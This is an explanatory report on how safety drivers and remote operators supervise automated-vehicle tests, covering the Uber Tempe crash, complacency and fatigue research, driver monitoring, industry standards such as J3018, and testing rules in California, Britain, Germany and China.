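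According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post published by the Arizona State Law Journal, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, and Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. That charge carries a minimum prison sentence of one year. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The judge accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). If she completed probation successfully, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour.

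The case for holding the safety driver responsible is strong. Uber had trained her and prohibited phones. The recording shows her placing a phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so this was not a momentary lapse. An attentive driver would have had at least two seconds to respond, which makes it a weak defence here to question, as in the law journal's post, whether a backup driver can reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

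The stronger argument in Vasquez's favour is about how Uber ran the whole trip. Uber had already caught 18 drivers using phones, so it knew that some of them broke the rule. It then left one person in charge of preventing crashes and rarely checked whether that person was watching. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off, and Uber's own software held back in emergencies. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and pointed out that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times successfully.

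Complacency can grow into a habit of looking away over many uneventful trips, and by the 73rd a driver may plan for it by setting up a television show before setting off. Complacency may not be the whole explanation, because many people do monotonous jobs without breaking safety rules. But Vasquez's guilt doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility for the conditions in which she worked, and those conditions matter more for preventing another death. Dismissing one distracted driver leaves the next one alone in the same car, whereas working emergency brakes would have protected Herzberg from any driver who looked away.

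### Why reliable automation gets less attention

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works. The NTSB reports that researchers have found it in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation, and also cites its own investigation of a grounded passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving a policy can therefore make its safety driver less effective, which researchers call an "irony of automation".

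A simple calculation shows how even a sensible safety driver can stop watching the road. Suppose an ADS makes a dangerous error once every 50 hours, and the driver has four seconds to catch it. If the driver looks away for five seconds, that overlaps with the four seconds only if it starts within a particular nine-second period. There are 180,000 seconds in 50 hours, so the chance is 1 in 20,000. A driver who looks away six times an hour would work for more than 3,000 hours, on average, before one of those times coincided with an error, and until then looking away would have no bad consequences.

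A company running 40 such cars at once, the number that Uber kept in Tempe, would have a driver looking away during an error about once every 83 hours. Drivers therefore learn from their own experience that looking away is harmless, even though the company's records could show that it isn't. This is one reason to have someone other than the safety driver judge how much attention is enough.

Google saw complacency develop during an early trial in 2012 and 2013. In *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues describe how the company let employees from outside the project supervise a system that drove within a lane on freeways. The employees received two hours of training and knew that the system was experimental and that cameras were recording them. By the end, every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point. Some used personal devices extensively,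 and some slept at the wheel for extended periods. Incautious behaviour occurred in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and in 66% of those longer than 30 minutes. These effects appeared within two weeks of regular use.

The difference between 11% and 66% exaggerates how quickly attention declines, because a longer session gives more chances for at least one lapse. But if lapses were equally likely at every moment, the long sessions would have to last about nine times as long as the short ones to produce that difference. If the short sessions lasted ten minutes, the long ones would have to last over an hour and a half. Attention therefore probably did decline with time, unless the people who took longer drives were also more careless. The participants had far less training than professional safety drivers, so the percentages don't apply directly to today's test crews. Waymo, which grew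 out of Google's project, cites this experience as a reason for developing cars that need no human supervision, but it has a commercial interest in promoting such cars.

### Fatigue in people who have slept enough

A safety driver can also lose vigilance without overtrusting the software. Favaro and colleagues distinguish between internal fatigue, which comes mostly from poor sleep, and task-related fatigue, which comes from the activity itself. The two can add up. Monotonous supervision causes task-related fatigue even in someone who has slept well, and vigilance can fall well before the person feels sleepy.

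Safety drivers can stop watching the road within minutes. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) describes an experiment in a Ford driving simulator that used the monotony of automated driving, rather than sleep deprivation, to tire participants. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes if participants had nothing else to do. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports a test-track experiment that recorded brain activity and found more fatigue and mental underload in automated driving. Both experiments concerned Level 3 systems, which don't require constant monitoring. A safety driver has more to do than those participants, but has to keep watching the road even when nothing is happening.

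The NTSB found no evidence that fatigue caused the Tempe crash. Vasquez had had time for seven hours of sleep the night before and had been driving for about 45 minutes. But fatigue can lead to distraction, because drowsy drivers tend to look for stimulation, and a phone provides it. If a company bans phones without making the work less monotonous, drivers still have one reason to use them.

### What working safety drivers report

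For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, researchers interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight companies in China between March and July 2022. Many had previously driven taxis or worked for ride-hailing services.

Some safety drivers supervised Level 3 vehicles that alerted them to take over in difficult situations, while others supervised Level 4 prototypes that would perform a minimal risk manoeuvre instead. Both groups had to take over before a situation became risky, without waiting for an alert.

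The interviews showed that companies and individual drivers had conflicting preferences about taking control of the vehicle. Drivers also described moral dilemmas and unclear responsibility, and the researchers concluded that drivers had to bear risks created elsewhere in the industry. Uber faced similar criticism, but these drivers had not been in a fatal crash.

The drivers preferred to learn about the software through practice, mistakes and conversations with colleagues rather than through lessons. Experience teaches them where the software struggles, but it could also make them complacent, because the system works most of the time. The study did not measure attention, and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals, so it can't show how often safety drivers stop watching the road.

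### Putting a second person in the car

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when needed, while the other reported events on the tablet and served as a second monitor. The NTSB had argued that a second person can spot hazards and that their presence reminds the driver to pay attention. Both points are plausible, but they rest on reasoning about one crash rather than a comparison of one-person and two-person crews. Uber's count of 18 drivers caught using phones doesn't show whether a second person helps either, because it covers time both before and after the switch to a single person.

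How much a second person helps depends on how closely both people watch the road. Suppose a safety driver working alone misses one hazard in 10. With a co-driver who watches equally well and independently, the pair would miss one in 100. If the co-driver spends half the time looking at a screen and so misses 55% of hazards, the pair misses 5.5 in 100. If the safety driver also relaxes because someone else is watching, and now misses two hazards in 10, the pair misses 11 in 100, more than the 10 in 100 the safety driver missed when working alone.

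These figures are invented, but they illustrate why adding a co-driver isn't enough. The co-driver also has to warn the driver, who then has to react, and there may not be time for both if an error develops quickly. The two may also distract each other or agree to ignore a rule. Uber's new training covered communication between them, which addresses part of the problem.

### Cameras that watch the driver

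A camera can measure where a person is looking, and software can respond immediately. When a safety driver had looked away from the road for several seconds, Uber's new cameras sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. This is much better than recording video that nobody watches.

The exact length of "several seconds" matters a great deal. Vasquez looked down for about five seconds before the crash. A chime after three seconds would have sounded about three seconds before impact. Under full braking, the car needed the distance it covered in a little over one second to stop, so she would have had about 1.8 seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake, which might have been enough. A chime after five seconds would have come too late for the car to stop. But a short threshold produces many alerts. Seven of her 23 looks down in the last three minutes lasted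 at least three seconds, so a three-second threshold would have set off the chime about once every 25 seconds.

The report to the supervisor might have been more useful than the chime. The driver's 26.5-second look happened more than 23 minutes before the crash, so a supervisor on duty to read the report would have had time to call her and end the test. Uber employed 16 supervisors for 254 safety drivers in Tempe.

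A camera is worse at detecting a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that eyes on the threat and hands on the wheel are incomplete measures of engagement, because the driver must also understand that action is necessary. Drivers may also learn to keep each glance away from the road just below the threshold. The camera in Vasquez's car did not show her phone, so a reviewer would have seen her looking down but not what she was looking at.

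Drivers can also ignore warnings. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites two Tesla crashes, in 2016 and 2018, in which drivers failed to stay attentive despite warnings. Those drivers were customers using driver assistance and had no supervisor who could take them off the road.

EU rules require all new vehicles manufactured from 7 July 2024 to have a system that warns of drowsiness and inattention, according to *Driver-Net* (2025). *Driver-Net* describes software that combines several camera views to estimate whether a driver is ready to take over. The software is designed for Level 3 cars that request a takeover, but a person who is ready to answer a request may still overlook an error when the car makes no request. Francesca Favaro, who led Waymo's research on safety practices, said that cameras can help but that technology alone isn't the solution,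 as reported in Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022).

### Breaks and shorter shifts

Before the crash, Uber required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours of driving and recommended one after two and a half. After the crash, it required a break after two hours and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

Vasquez had been on public roads in Tempe for 39 minutes, which is below all of these limits. They are also long compared with the 15 minutes after which researchers expect signs of fatigue in monotonous automated driving, and with the 30-minute sessions in Google's trial. Swapping seats with a co-driver every half hour would fit that evidence better, although each change interrupts the test and the new driver needs a moment to take in the traffic. Waymo's framework includes "adaptive scheduling", which lets a company adjust the work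 to each person instead of giving everyone the same limit.

Breaks reduce tiredness, but a driver who wrongly trusts the car to handle a junction will still trust it after a break. Breaks also can't make up for lost sleep, and drivers may not ask for one if admitting that they are tired would lose them pay or favour. In February 2018, Uber reminded supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined, but this was the only communication about fatigue that the company had produced.

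### Giving the driver something to do

Waymo's framework also includes "supplemental engagement", one of five methods listed in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022). It is meant to counter monotony with extra mental activity, such as an interactive task in the car. It is difficult to find a task that keeps drivers alert without distracting them from the road. Uber's tablet gave drivers a task, but they had to look away from the road to do it.

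*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a test-track study of whether talking with a voice assistant relieves the fatigue of monotonous driving. Participants rode in an automated vehicle for about 55 minutes, rated their sleepiness and responded to a takeover request on the last lap. They could take their hands off the wheel and do some other things as long as they remained ready to respond. Safety drivers may not be allowed to do this, and they may not receive a takeover request. Such a study can therefore show whether conversation keeps people awake, but not whether they would notice an error without a warning while talking.

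A task about the road seems more promising, such as having the driver say aloud which hazard ahead is most likely to cause a takeover. A co-driver would notice if the answers stopped or no longer matched the traffic. Drivers could still learn to recite the obvious hazards automatically, and speaking takes a little attention away from everything else.

Regular stretches of manual driving are another way to break up the monotony, and they may also preserve driving skills. People who only observe could lose some of their ability to drive, according to an article from Bangor University about the supervised Uber and Wayve taxis in London. This is a concern rather than a measured effect in safety drivers. Manual driving doesn't test the policy, so companies have a reason to keep it short. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how well the various measures against fatigue work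 and how they compare.

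## What do standards and laws require of the people who supervise a test?

After the Tempe crash, Uber voluntarily put two people in each test car, installed cameras that reacted when a driver looked away, and required a break every two hours. California's rules for test drivers, revised in April 2026, still don't require a second person, a camera or a break for passenger cars. An industry guide recommends all three, but companies don't have to follow it.

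A company can disregard an industry standard without breaking the law. Permit conditions apply only to companies that want the permit, and the authority can restrict or withdraw the permit of a company that breaks them. Road traffic law applies to everyone, including a safety driver whose car is steering itself.

### What the industry recommends

SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, known as J3018, is a voluntary standard for training safety drivers and running supervised road tests. It first appeared in 2015. For the current edition, published in December 2020, SAE added material from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2019 guide and upgraded the document from an "information report" to a "recommended practice".

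The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that companies prepare a safety driver in stages:

1. **Selection:** The company checks the applicant's driving and criminal records, gives them a driving test and interviews them. It looks for people who are interested in the technology but expect it to fail.
2. **Manual driving:** In the classroom and on a closed course, trainees learn about stopping distances, evasive manoeuvres and staying alert. They then drive manually in the kind of traffic where the tests will take place, and take a written and a practical exam.
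3. **Training on the ADS:** Trainees learn what each sensor does badly and how to tell whether the ADS is on. On a closed course, actors perform scripted movements in front of the vehicle. Instructors then add situations that the ADS can't handle.
4. **Supervised road driving:** After another exam, trainees drive on public roads with experienced staff, sometimes starting as a co-driver. Instructors never introduce faults on public roads.
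5. **Refresher training:** Drivers retake exams and return to the closed course to practise skills they rarely use on the road. Companies retrain drivers after a violation or a long absence.

Refresher training becomes more important as the software improves, because drivers get fewer chances to practise takeovers. But the guide sets no minimum training hours and no pass mark, so each company decides how difficult its exams are. Training alone is not enough either, since the safety driver in Tempe had completed Uber's course.

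The guide also asks companies to limit daily working hours, counting time spent supervising the ADS, driving manually and working outside the vehicle. The consortium found no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers, so it refers companies to US limits for other jobs: eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, 11 hours of driving for truckers carrying cargo, and 12 hours for train crews. Such limits can prevent exhaustion, but Google's participants often became careless in sessions lasting just over half an hour.

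A company should also monitor each driver's alertness, eyes, head and hands. If the monitoring equipment gives no immediate warnings, someone should periodically review the data. The company decides how often. Uber's supervisors rarely looked at their recordings, but they could have claimed to comply under a loose reading of "periodically".

### Releasing new software

New software can make a driver's experience out of date. Under the consortium's guide, a new version must pass tests of its components, both individually and together, and regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The crew then receives a list of the changes and their effects before driving.

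SAE International recommends that experimental software monitor itself for faults in safety-critical functions. Alternatively, developers can first run it in "shadow mode", in which it computes commands but doesn't control the vehicle. Engineers may adjust the software during a road test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. New testers should work with experienced ones.

Under J3018, developers should also check that added equipment doesn't interfere with the original vehicle's systems. This check isn't enough if they fix the interference by removing a safeguard, as Uber did when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

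Learned policies make regression testing harder. Retraining a neural network to handle roundabouts changes weights it also uses at other junctions, so its behaviour may change in places the engineers didn't intend. Regression tests detect these changes only if they include those places. A cautious release would start with a few vehicles and experienced crews on familiar routes, and add vehicles only after engineers had reviewed the first drives.

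### Why J3018 leaves out remote test drivers

A remote fallback test driver supervises a prototype from outside the vehicle and takes over through a data link. SAE International's J3018 defines the role but gives no guidance on it. SAE said in 2020 that too little was published or known about this kind of testing for "even preliminary guidance", and that it intended to cover the subject in a later edition.

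This was a reasonable decision for a standards body without evidence, but it means that J3018 stops applying when a company moves its safety driver from the car to an office, just when the driver can no longer feel the car's movement and starts to depend on a network connection. The consortium's August 2026 guide, AVSC (2026), covers the training of remote assistants, who leave the driving to the ADS, but not the training of remote drivers.

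Companies can ask outsiders to check whether they follow voluntary guidance. In December 2021, AVSC announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. An audit like this examines a company's procedures but doesn't measure how many dangerous errors its drivers would catch.

### California's permits

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test an ADS on public roads. Under the testing rules adopted in April 2026 and contained in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company must first test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the intended ODD as closely as practicable. It must also be able to pay at least $5 million in damages.

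For testing with a safety driver, a fee of $3,600 covers up to ten vehicles and 20 drivers, and the permit lasts two years. To test without anyone in the driver's seat, the company needs a second permit and must first complete a minimum distance in autonomous mode with safety drivers:

- 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) for most vehicles;
- 10,000 miles for vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less;
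- 500,000 miles for goods vehicles with a weight rating above 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), of which at least 100,000 must be in California.

A third permit, for deployment, allows a company to charge passengers. Under the old rules, a company could apply for this permit without having held a testing permit, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. Companies now have to get the permits in order. Heavy trucks, which could not be tested under the old rules, need another 500,000 miles without a driver before deployment.

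Under the current rules, a company that loses its permit to test with safety drivers also cannot hold a permit for driverless testing.

### Duties of test drivers

The company must name each test driver to the DMV. For the previous three years, the driver must have held a valid licence, had no more than one violation point and caused no crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs disqualifies a driver for ten years. The company must also enrol its drivers in a programme through which the DMV notifies employers when a driver's record changes, and immediately remove any driver who no longer qualifies.

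Test drivers must know the limits of the automated driving system (ADS) and be able to take over immediately. They must obey traffic law even while the ADS is driving, except when safety requires otherwise, so they must intervene if the car is about to run a red light, even if the road looks empty.

Training must include defensive driving, recovery from hazardous situations and practice behind the wheel with an experienced driver. The company must match each driver's experience to the maturity of the software. It designs the course itself and sends the DMV an outline. The California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program* already required this in the version in force in March 2024.

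Test drivers of heavy trucks must follow the same limits on working hours as other truck drivers and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. The requirements for test drivers of cars set no equivalent limit on hours.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

California regulates remote drivers almost as strictly as test drivers. Remote drivers need their own DMV permit and the same kind of driving record as test drivers, and the company must describe which tasks they perform and how it will prevent fatigue. Remote assistants need a valid licence, held for any length of time, and must be trained and certified for each type of request they handle.

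Safety drivers and remote operators must both be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it stopped. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* keeps these rules in force after a company moves from testing to deployment.

The requirements for assistants are lighter on the assumption that the ADS will reject dangerous suggestions. If it follows suggestions without checking them, a tired assistant can cause much the same harm as a tired remote driver. California requires the company to explain how it decides how many assistants to have available, but sets no maximum number of vehicles per assistant. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the DMV accepts foreign driving licences, so remote staff can work outside the United States.

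A company running driverless tests needs a redundant communications network and must describe what the vehicle does if the connection weakens or fails. Its safety case must also give the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the remote assistant. Since July 2026, remote staff have had to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

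### How the 2026 revision took effect

The DMV published a draft in August 2024 and a formal proposal on 25 April 2025. It held a public hearing in San Francisco on 10 June 2025, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. It revised the text in December 2025 and invited comments on a second revision from 21 January to 5 February 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

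The California DMV announced its final autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Some provisions took effect that day and others followed in stages, according to Trucking Dive. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*).

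Police can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" to a company when they see its vehicle break a traffic law in autonomous mode. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), gives 1 July 2026 as the starting date. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January, but July is more plausible because the rules containing the official form were not final until April.

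Previously, the DMV could respond to a problem only by suspending or revoking a permit. It can now also limit how many vehicles a company operates, or where, when and in what weather they operate, and it can require the company to put a test driver back in the vehicle.

### What replaced disengagement reports

Under the 2018 rules, companies that tested in California reported their disengagements every year. The new rules replace those reports with data on four subjects, according to the California State Assembly:

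- **System failures:** malfunctions that prevent the ADS from driving reliably, including each time a test driver takes over in response to one.
- **Hard braking:** braking in autonomous mode at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, if it reduces the speed by at least 3 m/s (11 km/h) on a road with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or higher.
- **Immobilisations:** stops in a traffic lane after which a driverless vehicle needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away.
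- **Distance:** the total miles travelled.

The definition focuses on hard braking because unexpected braking can cause rear-end collisions. The Assembly's paper cites research that classed 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 as rear-end collisions. But the definition does not cover a car that fails to brake.

Suppose a learned policy doesn't respond to a pedestrian and the safety driver brakes to stop the car. Pressing the pedal ends autonomous mode, so this apparently doesn't count as a hard-braking event. It isn't an immobilisation either, because someone was in the driver's seat. It counts as a system failure only if a bad decision is a "malfunction", and a learned policy can make a bad decision while every sensor and computer works as designed. The definition includes cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which the DMV could interpret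 broadly. If the DMV interpreted it narrowly, one of the most important kinds of takeover would no longer appear in the reports.

The old disengagement counts depended partly on how cautious drivers were, but they included takeovers that the driver considered necessary for safety, even when no component had broken. The DMV could collect this information again by stating that a system failure includes any driving decision that a test driver had to correct to prevent harm.

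### Federal crash reports

Under its Standing General Order of 2021, the federal regulator, NHTSA, requires companies throughout the United States to report crashes involving an ADS, whether or not they hold a state permit. The order covers crashes in which the ADS was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the ADS switched off shortly beforehand. TuSimple reported its crash near Tucson to NHTSA, although it claimed that the ADS had not been operating during those 30 seconds.

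NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or involves a pedestrian. They must report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000. California requires the same reports and will keep requiring them even if NHTSA withdraws its order.

Companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before the Assembly's hearing in June 2026. This number combines supervised tests with driverless services and isn't adjusted for distance driven, so it can't show whether safety drivers prevent crashes. Companies file no federal report when a takeover prevents a crash.

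States make most of the other rules. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get authorisation before operating automated vehicles commercially, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

### Britain, Germany and China

Britain relies on ordinary traffic law and voluntary guidance. A company doesn't need a special permit for a normal road trial if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, inside or outside it, can resume control. The Department for Transport's Code of Practice explains how to run a trial safely. Ignoring the code is not itself an offence, but a court may take the failure to follow it into account after a crash. BSI's PAS 1884, a voluntary guide from 2021, gives more detailed recommendations on safety operators.

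The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is binding, but it mainly authorises vehicles that can drive themselves without human monitoring and requires them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also created permits for automated passenger services, and these permits can cover trials. A safety driver in an ordinary trial remains responsible under the older traffic laws.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a company that tests automated or autonomous functions to get approval from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and requires someone to monitor the vehicle constantly. For a vehicle designed to operate without a driver, this person is the "technical supervisor" and must be on site during tests. In regular service, the technical supervisor can work elsewhere. They can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but they do not steer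 it.

Germany regulates remote driving separately. An ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 allows it for a five-year trial period. The person at the remote controls is legally the vehicle's driver and has a driver's responsibilities. Like California, Germany thus distinguishes approving a manoeuvre from steering, but it is stricter about where the supervisor of an autonomous test vehicle must be.

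In China, three ministries issued a national specification for road tests in 2021, and local authorities decide on individual tests. A company must first test on a closed site. Its safety officers need at least three years' driving experience, a good driving record and training on the system, and must be ready to take over throughout the test. The company must report a crash that kills or seriously injures someone within 24 hours, and the authorities can end the test. Some cities have since allowed companies to move the safety officer out of the driver's seat or out of the vehicle.

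China's transport ministry published guidance on commercial services in December 2023. It allows remote safety officers for fully automated taxis in approved areas, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. This limit is easy to check, but three vehicles that need help at once could still overwhelm one officer.

| System and legal force | Who supervises | Training | Remote staff | Reporting | Consequence of a breach |
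|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and consortium guidance: voluntary | Safety driver; a second person in early tests | Staged, with exams and refresher courses | J3018 omits remote test drivers; a newer guide covers assistants | Internal records of unplanned takeovers | No legal penalty |
| California: permit conditions | Test driver in the driver's seat, unless the company has a driverless permit | Company's own course; outline goes to the DMV | Permits for remote drivers; training for drivers and assistants | Crashes, system failures, hard braking, immobilisations and distance | Restrictions, suspension or loss of the permit |
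| Britain: voluntary code and binding traffic law | Driver or operator who can resume control | Recommended in the code and PAS 1884 | Operator may be outside the vehicle | Code recommends data recording; traffic law covers crashes | Prosecution for traffic offences; courts may consider the code |
| Germany: binding law and test approval | Driver, or technical supervisor on site | Must be reliable and familiar with the technology | Separate ordinance for remote driving | Conditions in the test approval | Loss of approval; testing without it is unlawful |
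| China: national specification applied by local authorities | Safety officer | Company training and three years' driving experience | At least one officer per three fully automated taxis under the 2023 guidance | Serious crashes within 24 hours | Suspension or end of the test |

### How Pony.ai lost two permits

The self-driving company Pony.ai lost permission for driverless tests because of a crash, and for supervised tests because of its safety drivers' records. In October 2021, one of its test vehicles, with nobody at the wheel, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to a report quoted by the California State Assembly, a diagnostic program had wrongly flagged a tiny rounding difference as an error in the vehicle's location and shut down the automated driving system, and the vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV suspended the driverless permit. Pony.ai corrected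 the code and recalled three vehicles, which NHTSA considered sufficient.

In May 2022, the DMV also revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers because the company had failed to monitor the drivers' driving records. This stopped its remaining tests on California's public roads. The Assembly's paper, whose dates are unclear, calls the revocation a suspension and reports that by the end of the year Pony.ai again had a permit that required safety drivers.

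The drivers' records could not have caused the crash, since no safety driver was in the vehicle. The DMV still had a good reason to act, because a company that doesn't check driving records may also neglect less visible duties. But the case shows that breaches are easiest to punish when they leave a record. The DMV can look up a traffic conviction, but it has no comparable record of a driver who spends a third of the trip looking at a phone.

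Under the 2026 rules, the DMV could have reduced Pony.ai's fleet or restricted where it drove until the company had checked its records. That would probably have been more proportionate if only a few drivers were affected.

### Do the rules check procedures instead of performance?

Critics say a company can satisfy this kind of regulation with good paperwork, and California's rules give that criticism some support. A company must have a training course for its drivers and must drive 50,000 miles before testing without a driver. The rules set no minimum share of errors that drivers must catch and no maximum number of takeovers. Ten cars averaging 20 mph for 40 hours a week each could cover the 50,000 miles in about six weeks.

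The standards bodies have reasonable arguments for focusing on procedures. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants developers to adapt their programmes to their own technology and roads. A reaction time that is adequate in a slow shuttle could be much too long in a truck on a motorway, so a single pass mark would be too strict for the shuttle or too lenient for the truck. SAE's reason for omitting remote test drivers is also a reason not to set numerical limits before there is evidence to justify them. And a regulator that waited for crash statistics would measure performance only after people had been hurt.

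California has moved some way towards assessing performance. An applicant must now submit a description of its safety case, with evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The company must also analyse the data from its supervised tests before applying for a driverless permit, and the DMV can demand more information. The DMV could therefore discover that a company's cars needed constant takeovers. However, the company chooses much of the evidence, and the rigour of the review depends on the DMV's staff and experts.

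Regulators could also test safety drivers directly. The consortium already recommends closed-course exercises with deliberate faults, so regulators could require companies to report how many faults each driver missed and how long the corrections took. The test should come after an hour or more of uneventful driving, when attention is more likely to have declined. The results would still overstate how well drivers perform on public roads, because drivers know they are on a test course and probably expect something to go wrong. The test would also need many trials, because a driver who catches 50 out of 50 faults could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

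Attention data from real test drives would avoid the artificial setting. A company could report how often its drivers looked away from the road for more than two seconds, and for how long. These figures can't show whether a driver understands what they see, but they would have shown the problem in Uber's car before the crash. A requirement based on them would also be harder to satisfy with a well-written manual than a requirement to have a training course.

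Even good measurements are of little use unless a regulator acts on them. California's noncompliance notices carry no specified penalty, and the company itself must report each one to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reported a danger of injury. Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised TuSimple's account of its crash, argues that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company anyway. He told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that what happens afterwards is what matters.

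## What can a remote operator do when a vehicle needs help?

SAE International left remote test drivers out of J3018 for lack of evidence. Since then, Tesla has reported several crashes that happened while its remote staff were moving a car, and in February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Most of this evidence comes from commercial services, some with a monitor on board and some driverless. Little of it comes from supervised tests.

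Remote staff at Aurora can only advise the automated driving system in its driverless trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car. Whether staff advise or drive determines whether the driving system or the remote operator has to notice a pedestrian or a fence.

### A remote driving session

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for its ride-hailing cars, which it calls Robotaxis. Tesla's reply to Markey, dated 26 March 2026, and its crash reports give most of the steps:

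1. The car stops and the ADS asks for help. A passenger can also ask, and before two of the crashes the safety monitor in the car did.
2. Tesla's software assigns the request to an operator, who cannot connect to a car at will. The operator proves their identity with a hardware device, and the connection is encrypted.
3. The operator receives video, sound and data about the car's condition.
4. The operator tries milder help first, such as a new waypoint, a system reboot or a "nudge" that moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards.
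5. If nothing else works, the operator requests direct control. The ADS grants it only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, after checking the connection and the car's systems. (Elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary.)
6. The operator drives, and the software limits the speed to 10 mph (16 km/h).
7. The operator watches the video to confirm that the car is doing what they intended.
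8. The operator returns control to the ADS. Tesla doesn't describe this step. A cautious design would stop the car and let the ADS check its surroundings before moving off.

From the sixth step until the last, the remote driver has to detect every hazard. The ADS might still be able to brake for an obstacle, but Tesla doesn't list automatic braking among its safeguards for remote driving, and remotely driven cars have hit a fence and a barricade.

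### A remote assistance session

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service and says it has never used remote driving. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, dated 17 February 2026, a request for assistance works as follows:

1. The ADS finds a situation ambiguous and sends a question, even if it could proceed without an answer.
2. Software passes the question to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of request.
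3. The agent examines the scene. Waymo says little about the display, but at Zoox, another robotaxi company, the agent sees what the ADS detects and what it plans to do.
4. The ADS keeps control. It often resolves the question before the agent replies.
5. The agent answers the question or suggests a path. On average this takes "a matter of seconds" from the request, including transmission.
6. The ADS compares a suggested path with what its sensors detect now, and then follows, delays or rejects it. In a Waymo video, a car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the path that the agent suggested.
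7. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a question from any car. Control doesn't have to pass back, because the ADS never gave it up.

Waymo's ADS has to detect hazards itself. The company's remote agents do not watch cars continuously, and it says that requests to them are not meant to help avoid collisions. In a Santa Monica collision that the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but struck a student, who reported minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

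The ADS also has to detect that it needs help. In a silent failure, it sends no request, so a remote assistant has no chance to notice the mistake.

### Where the delay comes from

A remote driver always sees the past. The camera has to capture an image, a computer has to compress it, and the network has to carry it to a screen. The driver's command then needs time to travel back and move the steering or brakes. This example adds up to 0.3 seconds, although the individual values are only illustrations:

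| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures an image | 0.03 s |
| Computer compresses the video | 0.03 s |
| Network carries it to the operator | 0.08 s |
| Operator's computer decodes and displays it | 0.06 s |
| Network carries the command back | 0.05 s |
| Vehicle processes the command and begins to respond | 0.05 s |

In 0.3 seconds, a vehicle travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 6 metres at 45 mph (72 km/h). If the remote operator then takes one second to react and the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after a total of about 7 metres at 10 mph and 55 metres at 45 mph.

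Because of the first four stages, the picture is also 0.2 seconds old when the operator sees it. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 10 mph moves 0.9 metres and a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second moves 1 metre, so both are further along than they appear. Slowing the vehicle reduces the error in its apparent position but not in the cyclist's.

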